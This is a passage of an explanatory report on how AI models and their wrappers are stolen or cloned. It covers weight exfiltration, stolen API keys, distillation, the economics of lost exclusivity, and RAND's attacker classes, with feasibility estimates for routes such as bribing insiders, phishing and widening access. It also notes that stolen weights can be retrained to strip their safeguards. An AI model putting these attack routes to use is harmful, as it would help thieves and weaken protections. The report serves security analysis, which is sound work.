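# The theft and cloning of AI digital workers

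## What is taken when an AI worker is stolen or cloned

A digital worker is an AI model that a firm uses for a particular job, together with the instructions, tools and data that adapt it to that job. It might answer customers' emails, review contracts or process insurance claims. Its owner, the firm that developed or commissioned it, either uses it in-house or sells its services to others. Theft and cloning give someone else the use of the worker, or of a close substitute, without the owner's agreement. Because a digital worker consists of computer files, a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. The owner can still use the worker or sell its services, but is no longer the only one able to offer it.

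### Weights, API and wrapper

The core of a digital worker is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer trains the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files, terabytes in size for the largest models.

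Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is far cheaper than training it. The operator loads the weights onto suitable chips, which take in a request as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate an answer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At those prices, the training money would have bought more than fifteen trillion tokens of answers. The figures are old, but the gap between them explains why weights are worth stealing, since whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it. The report lists only two other things a thief would need to run the model: computing power for inference, and the architecture (the layout of the network before training), which a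 thief might work out from the weights.

Most customers use the model through an API (application programming interface) and never receive the weights. The customer's software sends a request with a secret key that identifies the account, and the owner's servers run the model and return the answer. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI explaining in 2023 that this arrangement let outsiders use its most capable models while the weights and source code stayed under its control. Some developers keep a model to themselves, some let API customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own needs), and some release open-weight models, whose files anybody can download.

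An API exposes a model's behaviour, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an outsider can also infer part of the model's architecture from its outputs and response times.

To work as a claims handler, a general model needs a wrapper of instructions, tools, memory, company data and the software that ties them together. *Building agents with Skills*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares a general model to a mathematical genius working out somebody's tax return from first principles, when most people would rather have a tax professional who has done thousands. Much of the wrapper is surprisingly ordinary material, such as the folders described in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. These contain a text file of guidance and, where the job needs them, reference documents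 and small programs. The model opens them only when a task calls for them. Anthropic likens writing such a folder to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire.

Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes a real AI claims handler, Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils in a power cut. A planning agent starts the work. Other agents check that the policy covers the loss, that there was bad weather at that place and time, and that nothing suggests fraud. Another works out the payment, an audit agent writes up the decisions, and a separate agent monitors data security throughout. A human then decides whether to pay. The model weights alone would not be enough to run such a system, because it also needs policy terms and local weather records from outside.

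Larkfield, an invented firm, sells a claims handler of this sort to mid-sized insurers. It trained an open-weight model further on ten years of settled claims, keeps the resulting weights on its own servers and sells access through an API. Its handler catches padded claims more often than competing products do, and insurers pay extra for that. This extra is the handler's premium, the part of an AI worker's price above running cost that comes from being better than its substitutes. A clone threatens the premium because it gives insurers a close substitute.

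Many owners have less to guard than Larkfield does. Allianz, for example, has announced that it is building claims agents with Anthropic. When a firm builds on another company's closed model in this way, the developer owns the weights, so the firm has only the wrapper to guard.

### The comparison with an employee who leaves

Suppose Larkfield also employs human assessors, and the best of them resigns to join a competitor. Larkfield loses her labour and must replace her, while the competitor gains one assessor, who can handle only one person's share of claims.

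After the theft, Larkfield still has its claims handler. It processes Monday's claims as well as it did Friday's, and the insurers see no difference. But Larkfield has lost exclusive use of it. The competitor has gained more than a single worker, since it can run the copied weights on as many machines as it can pay for. A human recruit would be more valuable in one respect, because she would keep learning in her new job, whereas the copied weights stay as they were on the day of the theft unless somebody trains them further.

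The cost of lost exclusivity depends on what the taker does with the copy. A competitor that offers the copied handler to Larkfield's own customers will lower Larkfield's prices. If a foreign intelligence service only studies the model, Larkfield may never lose a contract as a result, though the service could do a lot of harm elsewhere.

A human employee's departure still matters when that employee builds digital workers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that researchers carry the techniques behind AI systems in their heads, as well as recording them in code and documents, and that some techniques are compact enough to be revealed in casual conversation. An engineer who leaves Larkfield takes her labour with her, as the assessor did, and may also take some of the knowledge needed to build its digital workers.

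### Four ways to lose the same worker

Larkfield could lose its claims handler in four ways, and they leave it in quite different positions.

| What the thief takes | What the thief then holds | What the thief still needs | Can Larkfield cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An exact copy of the model | Chips, engineers, a wrapper, updates, customers | No |
| Access | A working key or account | Buyers, if the aim is resale | Yes |
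| Behaviour, through the API | An imitation | A model to train, chips, a wrapper, fresh answers, customers | Only from further answers |
| Wrapper or know-how | Instructions, programs, data, methods | A model, or the means to train one; customers | Only from live connections |

Taking the weights means getting the files out of Larkfield's systems, which security specialists call exfiltration. Whoever then runs them has a second, identical instance of the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, says that most other defences stop mattering at that point. Monitoring the API does not help against somebody who runs the model elsewhere, and further training can strip out the restrictions that the developer built in. The owner also cannot recall the stolen files or force a fix on the people who hold them.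 Bengio and colleagues make this point about weights that a developer releases on purpose, and contrast them with closed models, which the host can update for every user at once.

The copied handler still lacks Larkfield's policy databases and weather feeds, and it misses every later improvement. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation overtakes it. Nevo thought it depends on the thief's purpose. Somebody who wants to do serious harm with a dangerous model can do so whatever the developer releases later. If the thief is competing to have the best models, obsolescence does matter, he said, although the theft might still be worth years of progress. A thief in the claims business is competing in this way, so Larkfield can recover some of its lead by improving faster than the copy does. Larkfield began with a model that anybody can download, so stealing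 its weights saves the thief only the extra training and the ten years of claims behind it, whereas stealing the weights of a leading closed model would save nearly all the work of developing it.

Stolen access is the use of a model through someone else's credentials or account. It is also called LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that most digital workers run on. Suppose an employee at one of Larkfield's client insurers leaves the insurer's API key in a public code repository. Whoever finds it can run the handler on Larkfield's machines at the insurer's expense, with the latest updates and the whole wrapper in place. Of the four losses, this comes closest to a theft of labour, since the thief uses working time that someone else pays for. Larkfield remains the only source of the handler, so once it cancels the key, the thief has only the answers already received. A thief who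 collected those answers systematically could use them to build an imitation.

Imitation works through distillation, the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and distilling someone else's model is lawful if its owner permits it. The practice becomes contentious when, say, a rival opens an account with Larkfield, submits a hundred thousand made-up claims and trains its own model on the decisions. The rival's model then behaves similarly to Larkfield's but has different weights. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that firms can misuse distillation to acquire a competitor's capabilities while saving development time and money. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, unauthorised distillation of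 the leading American models breaks their developers' terms of service. Breaking a contract is different from stealing a file, so the practice is better described as disputed than as illegal.

Larkfield can close the rival's account, but the student model will keep working. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher model. A rival that relies on distillation alone will therefore tend to lag behind Larkfield and need new answers after each improvement. An exact copy with the same wrapper and settings should treat every claim as the original does, including odd ones that nobody thought to test, whereas an imitation reliably resembles the original only in the areas that the rival's questions covered. The word "clone" refers to both where the difference does not matter.

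A contractor who copies the wrapper may need no chips, because Larkfield's instructions, fraud checklists and programs are files that can be attached to a model rented from any large developer. Anthropic published its folder format as an open standard in December 2025 so that the folders would work across platforms, which would also help a thief reuse them. The copied handler will be nearly as good as the original if most of the original's quality came from the checklists, but much worse if most of it came from the training on settled claims. Larkfield can shut off any live link to its databases, but it can't withdraw text already copied.

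Know-how about training is harder to value. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief can deploy stolen weights immediately, while a better training method provides no capability at first but may improve every model the thief later builds. The method is useful only to somebody with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without those could sell it to somebody who has them. Its value also fades as other researchers reach the same idea independently, which might take weeks or years.

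### Who might do it, and what outsiders can find out

Whoever takes an AI worker may be an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or licensed partner who misuses access that the owner gave them. Outsiders include criminals, rival firms and states, and Bengio and colleagues say that closed weights attract everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states. These groups probably want different things. A criminal group that wants money quickly can resell stolen access without owning any chips. A rival wants customers, so an imitation or a well-informed recruit may serve it better than files it would have to hide. A state with its own data centres can make full use of weights. These roles overlap, since an employee may be working for a rival or a government.

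Copying an AI worker leaves the original in place, so its owner may not know it has happened, and an owner who does know may prefer to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore have to rely on several kinds of incomplete evidence. Economists can work out how a copy should affect prices under stated assumptions, but this doesn't show that it has done so. Threat analyses collect expert judgement on which attacks are feasible. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study of model weights, but feasibility is a poor guide to frequency. Court records are detailed, but some of the detail is allegation, and they cover only people who were caught and taken to court.

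Incident reports from companies, security firms and journalists cover more cases but are harder to check. Usage logs can reveal a customer harvesting answers on a large scale, but outsiders usually see only the provider's summary of them. Laboratory experiments show what a copyist can achieve under known conditions, which may be easier or harder than those a real thief would face. Company disclosures describe only the protections a firm is willing to discuss. Market data can show how quickly a price premium shrinks, but prices fall for many reasons, and the effects of ordinary competition can look much like those of cloning.

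## Economic theory: how a copy lowers the price an owner can charge

The price of a digital worker depends on what clients could hire instead. Suppose that an hour of its work is worth v to a client and an hour of the best substitute is worth vₛ, and that competition has pushed the substitute's price down to its running cost, cₛ. A client who hires the substitute comes out ahead by vₛ − cₛ. One who hires the original at price p comes out ahead by v − p, and has no reason to leave as long as v − p is at least as large. The owner can therefore charge at most

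p = cₛ + (v − vₛ)

which is the substitute's running cost plus the difference in quality, measured in money. Subtracting the owner's own running cost gives the margin. When both workers cost the same to run, the margin is simply the quality difference, v − vₛ.

Suppose an hour of Larkfield's claims handling is worth $50 to an insurer, an hour of the next best product is worth $20, and every handler costs $2 an hour to run. If the next best product sells at cost, the insurer gains $18 an hour from it, so Larkfield can charge up to $32 and keep $30 after running costs. A clone changes only the insurer's next best option, which changes the price Larkfield can charge.

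| Best substitute | Worth to the insurer | Larkfield's highest price | Larkfield's margin | Insurer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker rival product | $20 | $32 | $30 | $18 |
| Imitation | $44 | $8 | $6 | $42 |
| Exact copy | $50 | $2 | $0 | $48 |

The imitation closes 80% of the quality gap ($24 out of $30) and removes 80% of Larkfield's margin, even though it is still a worse product and Larkfield may not lose any clients to it. The money Larkfield loses goes to the insurers, who get the same work for less.

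Economists who study software and music piracy use the same rule. *Digital Piracy* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2010) surveys models in which a buyer gets θq − p from an original of quality q and price p, and αθq − c from a copy, where θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, α is the fraction of the quality that survives copying, and c is the cost of obtaining the copy. Belleflamme and Peitz note that the seller should set its price as if it faced a rival firm offering quality αq at price c. If the original is worth $50 to a buyer and the imitation is worth $44, α is 0.88 and Larkfield's price ceiling is again $8.

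The imitation may be worth less to some clients than to others. Suppose that 40 of Larkfield's 100 clients handle difficult commercial claims, for which the imitation is worth only $30 an hour. Larkfield could charge those 40 up to $22. If it charges everyone $8, it keeps all its clients and makes $600 when each buys an hour. If it charges everyone $22, it loses 60 clients and makes $800 when each of the other 40 buys an hour. Belleflamme and Peitz call the low price "deterrence" and the high price "accommodation". Someone who saw only the price list would see the price fall from $32 to $22 but would not know that Larkfield had lost most of its clients.

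The best substitute may also be a person. An assessor who does $50 of work for a wage of $40 leaves the insurer $10 better off. That is less than the $18 it would gain from the weaker rival product, so she has no effect on Larkfield's price. Without the rival product, Larkfield could charge at most $40, because the insurer could hire her instead. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) finds a similar limit in a model where local firms buy AI from a foreign supplier with market power. The most the supplier can charge for each use depends on what the displaced workers could earn elsewhere, and a monopolist typically charges that maximum.

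The price of an exact copy falls all the way to $2 only if sellers compete, though in the textbook case two sellers are enough. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models this competition between AI providers that have the same technology and computing cost and have already paid for development. Customers can subscribe to several providers and send all their work to the one that charges least for use. Each provider can therefore win business by undercutting the others, until the price only covers running cost. Larkfield's past spending on development does not prevent this, because selling at $3 still earns it more than not selling.

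### Recovering the cost of development

Suppose Larkfield spent $60 million developing its handler, which now earns a margin of $10 million a month. Larkfield needs six months to get its money back. If the handler becomes obsolete after twelve months, the remaining six bring in $60 million of profit, some of which has to pay for projects that failed.

If somebody publishes a working copy at the end of month 3, the margin disappears. Larkfield has earned $30 million and will never recover the other $30 million it invested. The copy costs it $90 million in total, or nine months of margin, because it also loses the profit it expected. A copy that appears three months before obsolescence costs Larkfield $30 million, but by then it has recovered its investment in the handler. If an imitation arrives at the end of month 3 and removes 80% of the margin, Larkfield earns $2 million a month for the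 rest of the year and ends up $12 million short of recovering its investment.

Real AI models lose market share quickly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace whose customers can change models by editing a single setting. A leading model's share of revenue there halves within about twelve weeks and falls by 96% in a year, mostly because rivals release newer models. A late theft could still cost the owner a lot of money, because the market grew about twelvefold over the same year, and the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less in dollars than at the start. Zhang and colleagues also think that large companies with tested systems probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, in which case an AI claims handler would keep its value for longer.

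Know-how keeps its value longer than model weights do. The capability that a developer carries into its next models loses an estimated 40% to 50% of its value a year. A thief who takes training methods could therefore do lasting damage even when the current weights are hardly worth stealing.

Copying may have its largest effect before there is anything to steal. If Larkfield expects a copy at month 3, it will not spend $60 million to earn $30 million, and insurers will never get the handler. Belleflamme and Peitz report this tension in the basic piracy models, where copies benefit buyers today but weaken the incentive to make better products later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an extreme version, in which AI laboratories compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Three racing labs get through a period of rapid AI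 progress in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a limit, partly because none could get ahead. Gan welcomes the slowdown because the concern there is labs that move too fast, but it would mostly be a loss for a product that carries no such risk.

### Wages of copyable workers

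Well before language models could do office jobs, the economist Robin Hanson considered how copying workers would affect wages. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) supposes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model of it, called an emulation or "em", on a computer. The em can do the scanned person's job, and anybody with the file and spare hardware can make another. Once about a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs, and there are a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects most wage premiums to disappear and almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. With Larkfield's running cost of $2, that would mean about $8 an hour at most.

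Most ems in Hanson's world fear "mind-theft", which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Only the last two matter to the owner of a claims handler. Hanson adds that slavery is possible but not very profitable, because em wages are so low. Likewise, a thief can make good money from stolen digital workers only while few other people have copies.

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that wages should fall all the way to hardware cost, because an em that earns more than that will lose its job to a copy willing to work for a cent less. A single defector would eliminate the margin for the whole clan, Hanson's word for all the copies of one person. Hanson answered that the clan pays for training and marketing, that its contracts forbid members to accept wages too low to cover those costs, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt. The reader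 complained that someone has to enforce the contracts, and that stopping clever ems from escaping would take an unprecedented advance in data security.

Hanson is right that somebody has to cover the fixed costs. At $2 an hour, Larkfield would never recover its $60 million, and no firm would pay to develop the next handler at that price. But the reader is right that the need to cover these costs doesn't keep the price up unless someone can keep copies off the market. Larkfield can bind its employees and partners by contract, much as a clan binds its members, but it needs security against hackers, who have signed no contract.

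### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose Larkfield has a 10% chance of losing its weights this year and the theft would cost it $90 million, for an expected loss of $9 million. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 4% lowers the expected loss to $3.6 million, so it is worth at most $5.4 million a year. It is probably worth less, since the $90 million assumes that the theft happens at month 3 and that the thief gives the handler to everyone. A determined rival might also give up on stealing the weights and train an imitation instead.

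How much Larkfield should spend is a separate question, and the standard model for it comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm stands to lose L in a breach. Before any new spending the chance of a breach is b, and spending z on security lowers it to S(z, b), with each extra dollar doing less good than the one before. The firm chooses z to make

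[b − S(z, b)] × L − z

as large as possible. It should stop when another dollar of security would save only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Larkfield's limit would be $3.3 million.

Larkfield might well spend less. Suppose z million dollars of security lowers the 10% chance to 10% divided by (1 + z), a formula from an example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model. The first million halves the chance, which saves $4.5 million. The second lowers it to 3.3% and saves another $1.5 million. A third would save only $750,000, so Larkfield should stop at $2 million, or 22% of its expected loss. The chance would already have fallen to 4% after $1.5 million of spending.

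The 37% limit depends on how the returns to spending diminish, and the guide cites work by Willemson and Hausken in which the limit does not hold. Some protection is hard to buy in small pieces. Half of a secure data centre may be worth very little, so a firm that needs a whole one might reasonably spend more than the limit.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, which may be too expensive to defend. The behaviour that Larkfield reveals through its API could well be such information, since any paying client can record it. The weights need to leave the servers much less often, if at all, so the same money might protect them better.

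The basic model counts only the firm's own losses, and Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for catastrophes. The guide describes a later extension that adds the harm to outsiders. If a theft would also do $200 million of damage to other people, the safeguard that cuts the risk from 10% to 4% is worth up to $17.4 million to society, but Larkfield would still pay no more than $5.4 million for it. The theft of a claims handler would probably do outsiders little harm. But if someone stole a model that can break into computer systems, most of the damage might fall on outsiders, and the owner's commercial interest would be a poor measure of how much protection the model needs.

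### When a copy does less damage

A competitor with stolen weights may have only enough chips to serve a tenth of the market. It would then charge slightly less than $32, fill its machines and turn other clients away. Larkfield could cut its price to win back the lost tenth, but it would earn less from everybody else, so it does better to accept the loss of $1 million a month. The thief also has a reason to keep quiet, because a price war or a public leak would destroy both companies' margins. Once the weights are public, the thief's shortage of chips no longer protects Larkfield, because any hosting company with spare machines can run the model.

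Private use has even less effect. If an insurer runs a stolen handler on its own claims, Larkfield loses only one client. But an insurer that built a handler for its own use, and doesn't sell it, benefits from cheaper or more accurate claims processing. A rival with a private copy could use it to offer cheaper policies.

Many clients would also hesitate to use stolen software. If the risk of lawsuits and trouble with regulators reduces an exact copy's value to insurers by $15 an hour, to $35, Larkfield can charge $17. An imitation might then lower Larkfield's price more than the exact copy does. Insurers untroubled by the imitation's disputed legal status would value it at the full $44, so Larkfield could charge only $8.

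The law can also raise the price of copies by making them risky to sell. Belleflamme and Peitz describe a model by Yao (2005) in which counterfeiters face a fine proportional to the price of the original, and competition pushes the price of a copy down to the level that just covers that risk. If the authorities catch one counterfeiter in five and set the fine at the price of the original, copies that cost nothing to make sell for a quarter of that price. An owner who cuts its price to compete with copies also lowers the fine, which weakens the protection.

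Part of what clients pay for may be impossible to steal. If $12 of the handler's $50 comes from updates, support and live weather data, the weights alone are worth $38 and Larkfield can charge $14.

Customers' experience with a product can also protect its owner. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a firm that adapts a developer's model for its own customers and improves with practice. Some of what the firm learns applies only to that family of models, so it would have to learn again if it changed supplier. This would help Larkfield against an imitation but not against an exact copy, because everything clients have learned about Larkfield's handler also applies to the copy.

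Buyers also seem less willing to switch than the formula assumes. On OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models kept about 80% of usage at six times the price of open ones, and Lisk (2026) found much more switching within the closed group and within the open group than between the two.

### When copying helps the seller

Some economists argue that piracy can increase a seller's profit. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, observe that software takes time to learn and customise, which makes a program more attractive if many other people use it. Pirates add to the number of users even though they don't pay. Conner and Rumelt found that, in some circumstances, a firm that leaves its software unprotected earns more and charges less.

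Belleflamme and Peitz explain the mechanism with an example based on a model by Takeyama (1994), given here in round numbers. There are equal numbers of professionals and casual users. Each group that uses the program adds $100 to the program's value for a professional and $30 to its value for a casual user. If nobody can copy the program, the firm does best to charge $60 and sell to both groups, which brings in $120 from each pair of one professional and one casual user. Selling only to professionals would bring in $100. Then a free copy appears that is 20% as good as the original, and the casual users take it. Both groups still use the program, so a professional values the original at $200 and the copy at $40, and will pay up to $160 for the original. The firm now earns $160 per pair, up from $120.

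Piracy helps the owner only if the copy is much worse than the original. In this example, the benefit disappears once the copy is 40% as good. At 88%, the quality of the imitation in Larkfield's case, professionals would pay only $24 for the original. Larkfield also has little to gain from extra users, because a claims handler is hardly more useful to one insurer when another insurer has it too. The argument fits general-purpose models better, because their users can share instructions and tools.

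Rival sellers make the outcome harder to predict. In a model by Shy and Thisse (1999), which Belleflamme and Peitz also review, two software firms earn more with free copying if network effects are strong, but compete harder on price if they are weak. Jain (2008) lets the firms compete for price-sensitive customers as well and gets nearly the opposite result. Without network effects, those customers make copies and the firms can charge everyone else more. With strong network effects, copying makes price competition fiercer. All these models cover people copying software for their own use, which is rather different from a competitor selling Larkfield's handler to Larkfield's clients.

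Copies can also act as free samples that lead people to buy the original. Larkfield could instead offer a free trial, which it could end at any time.

### Why some firms give weights away

Some developers publish their weights deliberately. Xu and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which lets anyone download its Qwen models and also charges firms to run them on its cloud. A developer can profit this way if it earns enough from services that do not come with the files.

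Such income may not be the whole explanation. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to estimate what firms gain by being open. They estimated that the immediate benefits were less than half of the immediate costs, and they attributed the gap to long-run gains. Outside developers adapt the model, its owner learns from their work, and the next version improves and attracts more users. Jamison and Yu do not observe these gains directly. They assume that firms chose their degree of openness sensibly, so they count any cost that immediate benefits don't cover as an investment in the future. Their method therefore can't distinguish a firm that was investing from one that misjudged.

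In the model by Xu and colleagues, the developer's best policy depends on how strongly experience ties a client to it. When the tie is weak, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee until a competitor arrives, and then lets the client leave. When the tie is somewhat stronger, the developer holds information back to make leaving harder. When the tie is very strong, the client's experience keeps it from leaving, so the developer can charge less and open up again, though not completely. A rule requiring full openness could lead the developer to give up on keeping the client and raise its fee before a competitor arrives. An owner who expects a leak might similarly give up on keeping clients and charge more before the leak happens.

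OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models but did not publish those of Muse Spark when it launched in April 2026. Jamison and Yu cite research by Habibi (2025) suggesting that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the state of the art. If that is right, developers mostly give away models that would have earned only a small premium. A thief who wants to make money would then target the models developers keep closed, preferably soon after launch.

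## Threat analyses: how weights could be stolen, and by whom

The thief's identity affects both the chance of success and the harm to the owner. A foreign intelligence service is more likely than a teenager to reach the same files. Much of the later work on this subject borrows its terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) wrote partly because companies that each define "secure" for themselves can reach very different conclusions about the security they need.

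Fourteen of the 32 experts interviewed for the study worked at leading AI companies, and most of the rest came from government or the security industry. The research team listed possible ways to get to the weights, known as attack vectors. A method qualified if the team found a real case of it working against some computer system, not necessarily an AI company's. It could also qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts then estimated how feasible the methods were for different attackers, though most commented on only a minority of them. They saw the provisional scores and debated them, partly in workshops. The final scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions, but the team overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible when known cases showed otherwise.

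### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into operational capacity (OC) classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably defeat attackers in the matching class.

| Attacker class | Effort behind one operation | Typical examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
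| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Intelligence agencies | SL4 |
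| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | The few operations that leading states care about most | SL5 |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more cautious than the others. Systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" all or most attacks of the matching class, while an SL5 system is one that somebody "could plausibly" claim thwarts most of them.

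These classes describe operations, so one country can appear in two classes. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, and they are unlikely to use one of those to steal insurance software. Larkfield's most likely thieves are its own staff, criminals and a rival's industrial spies, who all belong to OC3, so Larkfield needs roughly SL3. SL2 would leave it exposed to its own employees, because it does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

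### Nine kinds of attack

The list contains 38 methods in nine categories, and four of the categories are conventional hacking. Attackers can run their own code on a company's machines, usually by exploiting a software flaw. Hackers broke into LastPass, which makes a password manager, through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Attackers can also log in with real credentials, as hackers did at Dropbox in 2012 using a password an employee had reused. They can attack the system that checks credentials. In one long-running operation, exposed in 2012, the attackers forged a certificate that made their software appear to come from Microsoft. Or they can avoid the main defences, perhaps by finding a spare copy of the weights on a less secure server.

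The AI-specific category covers flaws in the software that trains and runs models, as well as distillation, because RAND counts mimicry as a way of losing a model. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning software is "shockingly insecure", partly because the industry is rushing, and that the documentation for some widely used tools has warnings against using them where security matters.

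In a supply chain attack, the attacker compromises something the target buys or downloads. The best-known example is the SolarWinds hack, in which a group linked to Russian intelligence hid a back door in a software update. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers picked more than 200 of them to spy on. Another category is physical access, which may require only a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that gives the attacker remote control of a computer. Unusual access to data or networks includes eavesdropping and the study of a machine's physical side effects. Researchers have shown, for example, that a phone lying on a desk can pick up a password from the sound of the keys. The last category is human intelligence, which means bribing or blackmailing employees, or getting a spy hired.

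The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking. They differed widely over supply chains, physical access, human intelligence and side effects such as sound and power use. They agreed mainly that nobody could be sure about the AI-specific attacks. An owner has to consider all nine categories, because excellent software security does not prevent bribery.

### Two routes to Larkfield's weights

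Scores run from 1 to 5, and each stands for a range of probabilities. They assume that one attacker makes one attempt on an ordinary technology company with only basic security. The estimates for methods that Larkfield's thief might use, taken from RAND, are these:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
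| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Widening access already gained | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

An outsider could try to recruit a Larkfield engineer who can read the weights. A lone hacker with a budget of $10,000 will probably fail, presumably because that is too little to bribe most engineers. A crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance of success, the same as an intelligence agency on a routine operation. Getting a spy hired takes more patience, and only states have much chance of doing it. A disgruntled engineer who acts alone belongs to OC3, even if they know little about hacking.

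The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read the weights. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine 50 employees with that access, each of whom the chief executive trusts with 98% confidence. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. With ten such employees, it would be about 82%. The 98% is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but it explains why some of the experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical.

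The other route might begin with an email that persuades an employee to type a password into a fake login page. An amateur has roughly an even chance of succeeding at this. The password may only open a mailbox, so the attacker has to widen that access until it reaches the servers that hold the weights. Whoever broke into Uber in 2022 did something similar, using one employee's login to get into the company's security software and run programs on other machines. Amateurs have only a 20–40% chance of succeeding at this stage, while a syndicate's chance is still above 80%. Almost anybody could realistically start with stolen credentials, whereas the insider route is open only to organisations with money and to Larkfield's own employees.

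Multiplying the figures for successive steps would count the earlier steps twice, because the score for widening access already allows for the attacker's ability to carry them out. None of the figures is the chance of a complete theft, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and the attacker still has to get the files out.

The scores also helped to set the security levels. A defence generally starts at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method it blocks. By this rule, protection against bribery would start at SL3 and protection against planted recruits at SL4. The cut-off makes sense for a single attempt, but if twenty attackers each have an independent 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

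Some of the 2024 estimates may already be out of date. RAND marked social engineering and all AI-specific attacks as liable to change very quickly. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI's growing capabilities are helping attackers find flaws and launch attacks on a larger scale. An amateur with a capable model may now perform more like the professionals in the next column. RAND also gave a crime syndicate only a 20–40% chance of succeeding with distillation, one of the few estimates that researchers can now check against laboratory experiments and usage logs.

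### Why the scores do not give a theft rate

Expert judgement is good for checking a list of threats for large gaps and for ranking those threats by difficulty. An owner can learn from it that a password is easier to steal than a chip's encryption keys without waiting for somebody to steal either. But these tables give the chance of success per attempt and don't include the number of attempts, so the 10% annual risk assumed earlier for Larkfield could not come from them. Calculating that risk would require estimates of how many people try each year, how many of them complete every step, and how far Larkfield's defences exceed the basic ones the experts had in mind.

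The number of known thefts is probably an undercount, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders cannot check the secret cases, but the experts' accounts make a lack of public cases weak evidence of safety, especially from states.

People in the field also seem to feel the lack of data. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations could expand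 its market. They also describe an independent review designed to catch any bias. Nevo co-wrote this paper and both RAND studies discussed here, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

### Ideas are harder to guard than files

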